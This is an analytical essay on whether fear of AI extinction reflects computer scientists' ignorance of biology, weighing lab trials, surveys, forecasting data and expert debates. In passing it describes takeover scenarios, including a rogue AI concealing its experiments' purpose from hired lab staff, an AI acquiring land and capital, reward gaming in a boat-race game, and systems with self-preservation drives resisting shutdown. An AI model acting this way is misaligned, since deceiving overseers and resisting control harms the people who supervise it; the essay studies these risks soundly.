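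Not all of the limits Amodei describes would apply to a rogue AI. It might ignore the rules on clinical trials, but it would then have to hide its work, which would make laboratories harder to use. His essay also shows that someone can fear AI without believing that thought alone can replace experiments. He accepts most of what sceptics say about experiments and still considers AI dangerous, partly because he expects it to run experiments itself. He says it could control laboratory robots or direct people, as a senior scientist directs graduate students.

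### Can a language model replace laboratory skill?

An AI that works through people depends on how well they can follow its advice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The study randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading language models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks relevant to worries about misuse, without instructions on how to do them.

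Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed three core tasks, the trial's main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could detect only a very large effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that the models made success less likely, to 2.62.

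People with language models did tend to get further through the tasks before getting stuck, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people with the models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

The trial supports the sceptics on one point. A model can do very well on written biology tests without being able to pass on the practical skill that laboratory work requires. The trial is weaker evidence about a rogue AI, which would have no reason to rely on beginners if it could hire trained technicians. The models of 2026 are also more capable than those in the trial. The trial didn't test whether an AI could choose the right experiments, the part of the work Amodei expects it to do best.

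### Whose enzyme was it?

Language models can sometimes come up with the right idea quickly. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, researchers asked an AI system how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They had spent years answering the question by experiment but hadn't published the answer. The system ranked the correct hypothesis first, but the researchers knew it was correct only because they had done the experiments.

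Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) makes a larger claim, that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database for interesting examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that the agents found more than 200,000 genes for the enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look, which would take an expert weeks or months. One agent noticed a series of short DNA repeats in viruses that infect bacteria, beside the genes for one of these enzymes and an unknown protein.

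According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, and Anthropic claimed that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise key features of the system around it.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who had recently finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, disputed even that. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he said his team had been sharing its research with Claude, and that Claude's finding matched it. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre says this research was unpublished, but that he can't show Anthropic took it. He thinks it more likely that the search involved more existing knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous"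 suggests. He repeated this in October, adding in Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026) that Claude had worked on a narrow problem with data experts had already processed.

Other scientists disagreed about how much Claude had done. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that letting an AI judge for itself what was interesting was "a real shift". Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the six people who wrote the paper were senior molecular biologists. He thinks AI is very good at "grunt work" when experts organise it.

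How much credit Claude deserves matters for judging how independently an AI can do research, but matters less for judging whether it can do without experiments. Even if Claude deserves all the credit, it searched DNA sequences that people had collected from living things, and people ran all the laboratory tests that followed. Nobody yet knows what the new system does or whether it could edit genes.

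Anthropic's laboratory is also an early example of the arrangement Amodei described, in which AI agents decide what to investigate and people do the practical work. A rogue AI could try to do the same by paying a laboratory to run its experiments. It would then have to hide the experiments' purpose from the staff, possibly for years as experiments failed.

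## Does a background in computer science explain the fear?

Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, has doctorates in microbiology and computer science. He doubts that an AI could easily make a virus that could wipe out humanity. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he compares the task to building a Lego model without instructions. The parts have to go together in the right order and at the right temperature, and if one piece is out of place, "the whole thing collapses".

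Xing's years in microbiology probably helped him notice this difficulty. The background claim, that people fear AI because they lack such training, is about what causes a belief, and the cause of a belief is only sometimes a reason to reject it.

### When the cause of a belief counts against it

Suppose someone flips a coin to decide whether to believe that it will rain tomorrow. Once she remembers how she formed the belief, she should give it up, because the coin has no connection with the weather. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, calls such a process "off track" and sets out the general form of a debunking argument:

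1. A certain cause explains why a person holds a belief.
2. That cause has no connection with whether the belief is true.
3. So the person isn't justified in holding the belief.

Kahane is mainly interested in moral beliefs that evolution may have produced, but the same form of argument can be applied to any belief. It is also easy to misuse. Some people have suggested that Karl Marx wrote about alienation because he had a painful skin disease that causes self-loathing. Even if they are right, what he wrote could be true, and the way to find out is to examine his reasons. Rejecting it because of the disease would be the genetic fallacy. Jong and Visala describe this fallacy in *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered* as confusing how people come to an idea with what justifies it.

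The coin is all that supports the belief about rain, whereas Marx's illness may only have drawn his attention to a subject he then thought about carefully. Kahane therefore holds that a debunking argument succeeds only if the off-track cause explains the belief with no contribution from anything that tracks the truth. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. Even a successful debunking argument doesn't show that a belief is false, since a belief based on a coin toss will sometimes be true.

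A lack of training in biology can explain why a mistake goes uncorrected, but not why computer scientists make that mistake in the first place. A sceptic who wants to debunk the fear of AI this way therefore has to name a specific mistake, such as the belief that cleverer species usually exterminate less clever ones. The sceptic then has to show that training in biology makes people less worried by correcting that mistake.

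Finding that biologists worry less than computer scientists would not show that misunderstanding biology causes the fear. Suppose that, whatever they studied, 60 per cent of people who have read the arguments for AI risk are worried, and 20 per cent of people who haven't. If half of computer scientists and a tenth of biologists have read the arguments, 40 per cent of computer scientists and 24 per cent of biologists will be worried. In this example, the gap comes entirely from how many people in each field have read the arguments, and knowing biology has no effect.

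Debunking also can't do much against someone who fears AI because of the coffee robot, since that argument is a few lines of arithmetic that anyone can check. According to Kahane, the origin of a belief matters most when people have run out of reasons and are relying on intuition. Estimates of the probability of extinction often rely on intuition in this way. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 per cent chance within a decade was not unreasonable, but also that nobody knows how to estimate it. If people's training biases them, it probably affects such estimates more than it affects the arguments.

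### Ten people and what they studied

The quickest test of the background claim is to look up what well-known people on each side studied.

| Person | Subject of highest degree | Stated view |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Computer science | Puts the risk of extinction at or near zero |
| Anthony Zador | Neuroscience | Doubts that machines would try to take over, but considers their objectives an unsolved problem |
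| Blake Richards | Neuroscience | Considers extinction by rogue AI extremely unlikely |
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas | Physics (bachelor's degree) | Ranks the danger far below nuclear war and climate change |
| Melanie Mitchell | Computer science | Argued in a 2023 public debate that AI is not an existential threat |
| Stuart Russell | Computer science | Thinks people could lose control of machines with fixed objectives |
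| Yoshua Bengio | Computer science | Compares the present course to Russian roulette |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Artificial intelligence | Considers a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade not unreasonable |
| Demis Hassabis | Cognitive neuroscience | Signed the 2023 statement on extinction |
| Dario Amodei | Biophysics | Gives a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly" |

Among the ten, two of the four with a doctorate in neuroscience or biophysics are worried, as are three of the five with a doctorate in computer science or AI. Like the warnings from evolutionary biologists, this shows that some people with training in biology take the risk seriously, but it's very weak evidence about whether such people tend to worry less.

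Adding two more people to the table would reverse the result. Sam Harris and Jeff Hawkins have argued about AI. Harris, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, is worried, and Hawkins, who has a degree in electrical engineering, isn't. With both included, three of the five people with doctorates in neuroscience or biophysics would be worried, compared with three of the six from computing and engineering.

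Because the table has five people from each side, it also can't show how common the fear is in either profession. All ten have spent much of their careers on AI, since people who never think about AI don't become famous for their views on it. The background claim is about what biology would teach people who haven't studied it, but the table includes nobody who knows biology and not computing.

Degrees are a poor guide to how much these researchers know about biology. Hinton's first degree was in experimental psychology, and he has spent decades trying to work out how the brain learns. Mitchell wrote a textbook on genetic algorithms, which solve problems by imitating natural selection. Hawkins has studied the neocortex for much of his life. Yudkowsky, whose argument that AI will cause human extinction relies heavily on evolution, has no degree.

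The stated views are also hard to determine. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts Hinton's estimate at about 50 per cent, whereas Axios gave 10 to 20 per cent. The estimates may cover different periods, or he may have changed his mind.

### What AI researchers believe

Surveys avoid the problem of choosing names by hand. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. For the latest survey, it emailed 19,874 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About a tenth replied, leaving 1,580 researchers after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. They answered in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report.

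AI Impacts asked researchers how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. When AI Impacts combined the answers to three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more. These estimates cover more than extinction, since people could lose power permanently and survive.

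So the fear is common among people who work on AI, but these figures don't show whether their training produced it. Answers to the same question in 2023 ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). Nearly all of these researchers must have had some training in computing, so that training can't explain why one of them answered 0 and another answered 100. It could still have raised the average. The average might have been lower if they had all taken a degree in ecology first, but we can't test that by surveying only AI researchers.

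Training is also a poor explanation for changes over time. The median rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in 2024, and AI researchers hadn't given up studying biology in between. (The mean rose much less, from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. People like round numbers, so a small change of opinion can move the median from 5 to 10.)

Researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential may be overrepresented in such surveys, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, according to Portfolio, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts looked for people to survey.

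A researcher can also give AI extinction a sizeable probability without thinking about it much. In a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would make false information easier to spread, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly set goals.

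Richards and colleagues suspected that most AI researchers wouldn't want to stop all AI research, and concluded that "at some level" these researchers recognise that extinction is a distant likelihood. The survey makes this inference doubtful. Half of the researchers put the risk of extinction or something similar at 10 per cent or more, but only about a third would have been most optimistic with slower progress over the next five years. About as many preferred faster progress. People can keep working on something they consider dangerous for many reasons, including the hope of making it safer.

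AI Impacts could fairly easily test the claim that a background in computer science explains the fear by asking its survey respondents whether they studied biology at university. Some probably did, since AI conferences publish many papers on proteins and brains. If those researchers gave lower probabilities of extinction than colleagues who did similar work and had read the same arguments, that would be the first evidence for the claim.

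### Comparing experts with forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, as its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes. The institute invited experts on various threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters took part. AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the superforecasters put it at 0.38 per cent.

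The superforecasters were much less worried than the AI experts but weren't chosen for their knowledge of biology, so people can be less worried without that knowledge. If a future survey finds that biologists also worry less than AI experts, researchers will need to compare the biologists with other outsiders, such as historians and accountants, who might worry just as little.

The tournament can't provide that comparison. Fourteen specialists in biological risk answered an associated survey about pathogens, but six worked on health security and only four worked in computational biology, synthetic biology or bioengineering. The institute had found some of its experts through their work on catastrophic risks, so we would learn little about ordinary biologists from these specialists' views on AI, even if it published them separately.

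No published study seems to have asked biologists and computer scientists the same question about extinction by AI and compared their answers. Combining separate surveys wouldn't work well, because small differences in wording can change the answers a great deal. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead, the answer was 2098.

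### Do sceptics know the arguments?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested a different explanation, that people dismiss AI risk because they don't know the case for it. Field emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience, most of them researchers who had written papers for a leading conference, and 111 took part.

Only 21 per cent of them knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. Another 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16 per cent who knew a little. (Field's abstract gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of the term, but his detailed results don't support that.)

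People who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion. The difference was larger for "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people. Of those who knew this idea well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that people can always just turn AI systems off if they behave badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

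Field concludes that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. Like the claim that computer scientists fear extinction because they misunderstand biology, this explains a view by what its holders haven't studied, and it has similar problems. People may learn the terms used in AI safety because they are already worried. Many of the safety researchers in the sample also came from a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety, so it isn't surprising that they knew the terms and were worried.

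Field also had some participants read a short warning by Russell or another writer, while others read a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions hardly moved, and the small changes weren't clear enough to attribute to the warnings. A few minutes of reading may be too little to change anyone's mind, but Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament* reports that the forecasters in the tournament also mostly failed to converge, after months of argument and with prizes for accuracy.

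The survey had no questions about participants' knowledge of biology, but it included the statement that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI systems, which is close to the subject of LeCun and Zador's argument. Participants rated this statement and eight others from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings for four of the statements.

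| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Future AI systems will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The three groups differ least on the first statement, and much more on whether people could turn a dangerous system off. If a mistake about survival instincts were the main thing separating worried people from the rest, the groups should differ most on the first statement. Most participants didn't know the term "instrumental convergence" well, but about half still expected such drives to emerge.

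Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one seventh, so there seem to have been only seven of them, too few for the averages to be very reliable. Across the whole sample, people who expected self-preservation drives were also more likely to think that AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. So a false belief about where drives come from could still be making some people worry.

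Field also found that, among the 111 participants, the most concerned knew slightly less about standard machine-learning concepts, such as Markov random fields. A sceptic could argue that they worry because they don't understand how AI works, while a risk proponent could use the same data to argue that the others are calm because they haven't read about safety.

### Employers and friends

Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the companies were gambling with people's lives. His former colleague Evan Hubinger then put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). A common explanation for such statements is that fear makes a company's product sound powerful.

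Some employees take this suspicion seriously. The non-profit Palisade Research has published interviews with twelve current and former staff of the leading AI companies. According to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, SMARTmania's Czech report on the series, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invites viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. Her colleague Neel Nanda puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent or more and says he would leave if he didn't think his work reduced it.

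But a salary could also push people the other way, since a company that might face strict regulation has a reason to play down the danger. Coxon says he has heard executives express fear in private and then choose calmer words for the press. Because a salary could lead someone either to exaggerate the danger or to keep quiet about it, it doesn't predict much about what they will say. Google employs both Hassabis, who signed the 2023 statement, and Agüera y Arcas, who wrote against it. Leaving Google in 2023 didn't end Hinton's worry, and LeCun is still unworried after leaving Meta.

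People's friends and colleagues may influence their views on AI risk more than their employers do, although the evidence is indirect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event, the median answer for the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40 and 60 per cent, while the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent. The questions weren't identical, but much of the difference probably comes from who chose to attend.

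Palisade's interviews have the same problem. It found people partly through its own contacts, and acknowledges that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview. Someone who meets AI researchers only through such events and interviews will overestimate how frightened the profession is. That could help explain why the background claim seems plausible.

People can choose friends who share their level of worry about AI, but friends can also influence how worried they are. A biologist who finds the idea of rogue AI silly may have picked up that attitude from colleagues rather than from studying ecology.

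Sceptics have other possible motives for their beliefs. Someone who has built AI systems for forty years has a reason to hope they are harmless, and so does anyone who would rather not live in fear. Kahane points out that debunking arguments can apply to both sides of a dispute. If someone proved that LeCun's estimate of zero came entirely from pride in his field, and that Yudkowsky's estimate of nearly 100 per cent came entirely from the people he talks to, neither estimate would count as evidence, but the chance of extinction would be unchanged.

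## Whose expertise bears on AI risk?

The four steps of the argument for extinction raise different questions, and nobody is an expert on all of them.

| Step | Fields that bear on it most | What biology can add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Capable systems that pursue goals | Machine learning, economics | How brains learn and come to pursue goals |
| 2. Objectives that differ from ours | Machine learning, decision theory | Where human and animal motives come from |
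| 3. Means to act | Computer security, engineering | How hard it is to make a virus or a protein that works |
| 4. No way to stop them | Security, political science, economics | How populations that copy themselves spread and resist removal |

Machine-learning researchers know most about the first step, because they can see what abilities training produces. But whether companies will build systems that pursue goals also depends on what customers will pay for, which is a question for economists.

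Experiments and decision theory both bear on the second step. Experiments like the one with CoinRun can show whether training gives a system the goal its makers wanted. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing between actions, is used to work out what a system with the wrong goal would have reason to do, as in the coffee robot example. Neuroscientists know far more about hunger and fear than computer scientists do, but how much of that knowledge applies to a machine depends on where its motives come from.

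Biologists can contribute most to the third step. Even there, they need security specialists to tell them how easily a program could break into a power company, and engineers to tell them what it would take to run a factory without staff. On the fourth step, ecologists can explain why a population that copies itself is hard to remove, but they have no special knowledge of whether a government would switch off a system that its hospitals and army relied on.

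AI safety researchers often disagree about subjects other than AI. Asterisk gives the example of how the economy will respond to weak AI systems. It also describes several ways that AI systems might take over. They might invent weapons or plagues, help one country crush its rivals in return for power, or legally buy nearly all the land and capital from people who produce less than the AI systems do. A virologist can judge whether an AI system could create a plague, but has no special knowledge of whether it could buy up the land.

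Some invented figures show how much one expert can change an estimate of the risk. Suppose the four steps have probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.49 and 0.5, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened. The third step can happen through any of three independent routes to power, each with a 0.2 chance of working, so its probability is 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49. Multiplying the four probabilities gives a risk of about 0.098. If a virologist proves that the plague can't work, the third step falls to 0.36 and the total to 0.072, a reduction of about a quarter. The proof would remove a larger share of the risk of literal extinction if the other two routes would leave most people alive.

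### Are computer scientists good judges of society?

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, has studied information technology policy for four decades. His paper *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the Journal of Cyber Policy, examines whether AI threatens humanity's existence. In Georgia Tech's announcement of this research, he says computer scientists "often aren’t good judges of the social and political implications of technology". He thinks they focus on how AI works, are overwhelmed by its success, and are not very good at putting it into social and historical context.

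This is close to the background claim, except that the missing subject is social science. Mueller also makes a version of the error claim. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024), which introduced an earlier version of his argument, lists three connected fallacies. They concern whether a machine could have general intelligence like a person's, whether it would have human goals and try to preserve itself, and how much power superior calculation would bring.

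One of Mueller's examples is a program that learned to score more points in a boat-racing game by going round in circles than by winning the race. Mueller attributes this to a fault in the reward, which programmers can fix, and denies that the machine was acting autonomously. He adds that such gaps between rules and intentions are common. In his studies of regulation, he has often seen clever people in an industry obey the rules and still do bad things.

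That comparison also gives reason to worry. For years Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut the engine's pollution only during them. Regulators could order a fix only after outside researchers had measured the exhaust on the road. Programmers likewise have to notice a fault in a machine's objective while they can still correct it.

Mueller's argument for calm also takes him outside his own field, into machine learning when he considers whether programmers can reliably repair a misbehaving system, and into engineering when he considers whether a data centre could maintain itself without people. He may be right about both, but by his own standard, readers should check with specialists in those fields.

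Seeing AI systems fail gives the people who build them one clear advantage over outside critics. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, for example, published the boat race in 2016, when they worked at OpenAI, as a warning about how easily a reward can go wrong. Both later helped found Anthropic. But watching a boat go in circles doesn't teach anyone how governments or competing companies will behave, so Mueller's criticism is much stronger on the fourth step than on the second.

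Mueller's argument is strongest on regulation. Different laws and institutions already deal with different uses of AI. Copyright law covers the copying of training data, for instance, and the Food and Drug Administration can oversee AI in medicine. Mueller would rather give these institutions specific rules than regulate AI as a whole. This works well for an AI product with a definite use, but it is less clear which institution would have been responsible for the agents that hacked Hugging Face, since their maker was only testing them.

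### Dinosaurs and the climate

Blake Richards, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar, three of the four people who wrote the Noema essay, explained their views in interviews in September 2023. All three had positions at Mila, the Montreal AI institute that Bengio founded. Sridhar thought the people who work on existential risk were too mathematical, and so paid too much attention to rogue AI and too little to misuse. Richards said they seemed uninterested in researchers who approached the subject differently, for example through social science.

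They also complained that the subject kept changing. When Lajoie explained why he didn't worry much about extinction, people usually brought up other serious harms, as if he had denied those too. Sridhar had heard people begin with an AI that has its own goals and then switch to an organisation that uses a powerful AI. To avoid this, the three preferred to talk about "rogue AI takeover". They didn't object to research on it, but they didn't want it to be a global priority. Richards would have supported a statement that researchers need to consider extinction from AI.

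Richards objected in particular to assigning probabilities to AI risk. He imagined a palaeontologist who wants to know a dinosaur's colour but has very little evidence. She could ask her colleagues how likely they think each colour is and publish the average, but she should admit that she doesn't know. In his view, people who worry about AI make up numbers, calculate with them, and then trust the result because it is a number.

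Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI partly supports this complaint. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six premises, much as in the virologist example, then said he would probably add a percentage point or two for scenarios his premises left out, which he admitted was unprincipled. Still, because he gave a probability for each premise, readers can see which ones they disagree with.

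Palaeontologists eventually worked out the colours of some dinosaurs. In 2010, researchers reported that microscopic pigment structures in fossil feathers showed that *Sinosauropteryx* had a ginger and white striped tail. Richards is right that a poll couldn't have answered the question, but new evidence could. Unlike with dinosaur colours, people have to decide what to do about AI risk before they know the answer.

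Richards compared the state of knowledge about AI risk to climate science in the 1970s, when the data weren't yet clear. He said he would make AI safety a priority if the evidence were as good as climate evidence was around 2000. He added that limiting industry too early would have deprived people of many of its benefits, and that limiting AI now could do the same.

Climate scientists of the 1970s knew more than this comparison suggests. In 1979, a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change now considers 2.5 to 4 °C likely. A government that waited until 2000 for better data would have delayed action by two decades and learned little more about that number. However, Charney's panel had physical models of the atmosphere, and there is no similar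 model of how people might lose control of AI.

### Should governments use the numbers?

Two computer scientists at Princeton, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, cite the lack of such a model as part of their argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They ask how a forecaster could justify a probability to someone who doubts it.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases, as an insurer does with the accident records of other drivers. But there are no earlier cases of superintelligent AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think that animal extinctions and the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether people will build it or lose control of it.

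Another way is to use a theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid large enough to threaten civilisation hit the Earth, but scientists have records of thousands of small impacts and can calculate from them how rare large ones should be. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin harvests. AI risk depends on future inventions and on how people govern them, which are much harder to model mathematically.

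That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which a government might trust if the forecaster had often been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on ordinary events doesn't help with very rare ones. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1 per cent. The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If an event has a true chance of 1 in 10,000, a forecast of 1 per cent is a hundred times too high, but it adds only about 0.0001 to the average penalty. By comparison, a forecast of 50 per cent always gets a penalty of 0.25. The exaggeration changes the score so little that it would take around a trillion forecasts to tell the two forecasters apart with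 confidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development that depend on such estimates. They prefer policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

One reader replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can say that restrictions are likely to increase it. The reader also thought policies should do some good if the risk turns out to be high.

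A government that declines to estimate the chance of a catastrophe still makes a judgement about it when it accepts or rejects a safety rule. Suppose a rule costs £1 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that would do £10,000 billion of damage. The rule is worth its cost if, without it, the chance of the catastrophe is above 1 in 5,000. A government that considers only these costs and rejects the rule is acting as if the chance is lower.

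Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of calculation because a large enough loss makes almost any precaution look worthwhile, however unlikely the loss is. They also think a government must be able to justify a burdensome rule to the people it burdens. A rule might backfire, and if it is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it by the same amount, its expected benefit is zero. These are good reasons to examine a proposed rule closely, but doing so still requires rough estimates, including of how companies and other countries would respond.

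### Does knowing about AI help people predict it?

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. At the end of 2025, it asked them to predict how AI systems would perform on a benchmark of very hard programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that the median expert predicted the best system would solve 14 per cent of the problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33 per cent. The institute inferred that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

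This was only one small benchmark. A reader pointed out that it had 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. The experts had in effect predicted two solutions for 2026 and five for 2030, so they were still far too cautious, but the whole error came from a handful of problems.

A larger test had similar results. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines 38 predictions from the 2022 tournament that could be checked by mid-2025. Experts in the relevant subjects and superforecasters did about equally well overall, and both did substantially better than educated members of the public, but both underestimated progress in AI. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly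 more likely to be true than novices'. The tournament's results are more favourable to experts, though they suggest that general forecasting skill can make up for a lack of specialist knowledge.

Superforecasters sometimes expect faster AI progress than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecasts of when an AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave an even chance of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037.

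If success had dazzled computer scientists in the way Mueller describes, we might expect them to predict too much progress. The panel predicted too little, although many of its members aren't computer scientists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

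Leading researchers have also overestimated AI. In 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously be better at the job within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists. Hinton was right that AI would become good at reading scans, but he underestimated how much else the job involves. This mistake fits Mueller's complaint better than a score on a programming test does.

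Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasts of milestones like these, because people can soon check them. They warn that a good exam score is often weak evidence of whether AI can replace a worker. It is even weaker evidence of what a capable AI would want, so someone with an excellent record of forecasting benchmark results could still be a poor judge of the second step.

### Choosing between experts

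In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can choose between two people who claim to be experts but disagree. He suggests considering their arguments, credentials, interests and past record, and how many other experts agree with them. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* recommends nearly the same tests to policymakers. The 2019 Facebook exchange in which Russell argued with LeCun and Zador is a good case for applying these tests.

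Goldman distinguishes claims that only an expert can check from claims that a layperson can check too. Russell's coffee robot is easy enough for a layperson to check, so nobody has to take his word for it. It is much harder to check how often real systems will behave like the robot, or whether engineers will build good enough safeguards. In such cases, Goldman suggests noticing whether one side keeps answering objections while the other can't. Here both sides had answers. Zador's agreement that the problem was important and unsolved counts slightly in Russell's favour. (Goldman warns against being impressed by quick and polished replies, which may only show that someone is a practised debater.)

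Counting a claim's supporters is of limited use because some may only be repeating others' opinions. Suppose a layperson thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a claim is true. An expert who endorses 80 per cent of true claims and 40 per cent of false ones then endorses it. The odds double from 1:4 to 2:4, so the chance rises to 33 per cent. If a second, equally reliable expert reaches the same view independently, the odds double again and the chance rises to 50 per cent. But if the second person repeats the first one's opinions 90 per cent of the time, whether they are true or false, the chance stays at 33 per cent, and adding more such followers doesn't change it.

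By this standard, Bengio's view counts for more than that of a commenter who simply agreed with Russell. Bengio had worked with LeCun for decades and shared a Turing Award with him, and he weighed both sides before giving his own opinion. Likewise, the hundreds of signatures on the 2023 statement support its argument only to the extent that the signatories would have noticed if it were wrong.

Credentials don't help much in judging this exchange, because the participants were all experts in different subjects. Russell had co-written a standard textbook on AI, LeCun had helped invent the methods behind modern image recognition, and Zador ran a neuroscience laboratory. Zador's training qualified him to explain where animals get their drives, but Russell hadn't disputed his explanation.

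To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by non-profit organisations, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. LeCun worked for Facebook, which had reason to avoid strict regulation of AI. Russell ran a research centre devoted to keeping AI under human control, and his book on the subject came out the following month. A layperson could reasonably discount both men's views a little.

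Goldman is more concerned about biases that affect a whole field, since an outsider who asks a second expert will then hear the same mistake again. Sceptics suspect computer science of such a bias. But the main disagreement in the 2019 exchange was between computer scientists, so a bias shared by the whole field can't explain why they took different sides.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best test of expertise, because claims that only experts can judge sometimes become easy for anyone to check. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether a solar eclipse would be visible from Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens.

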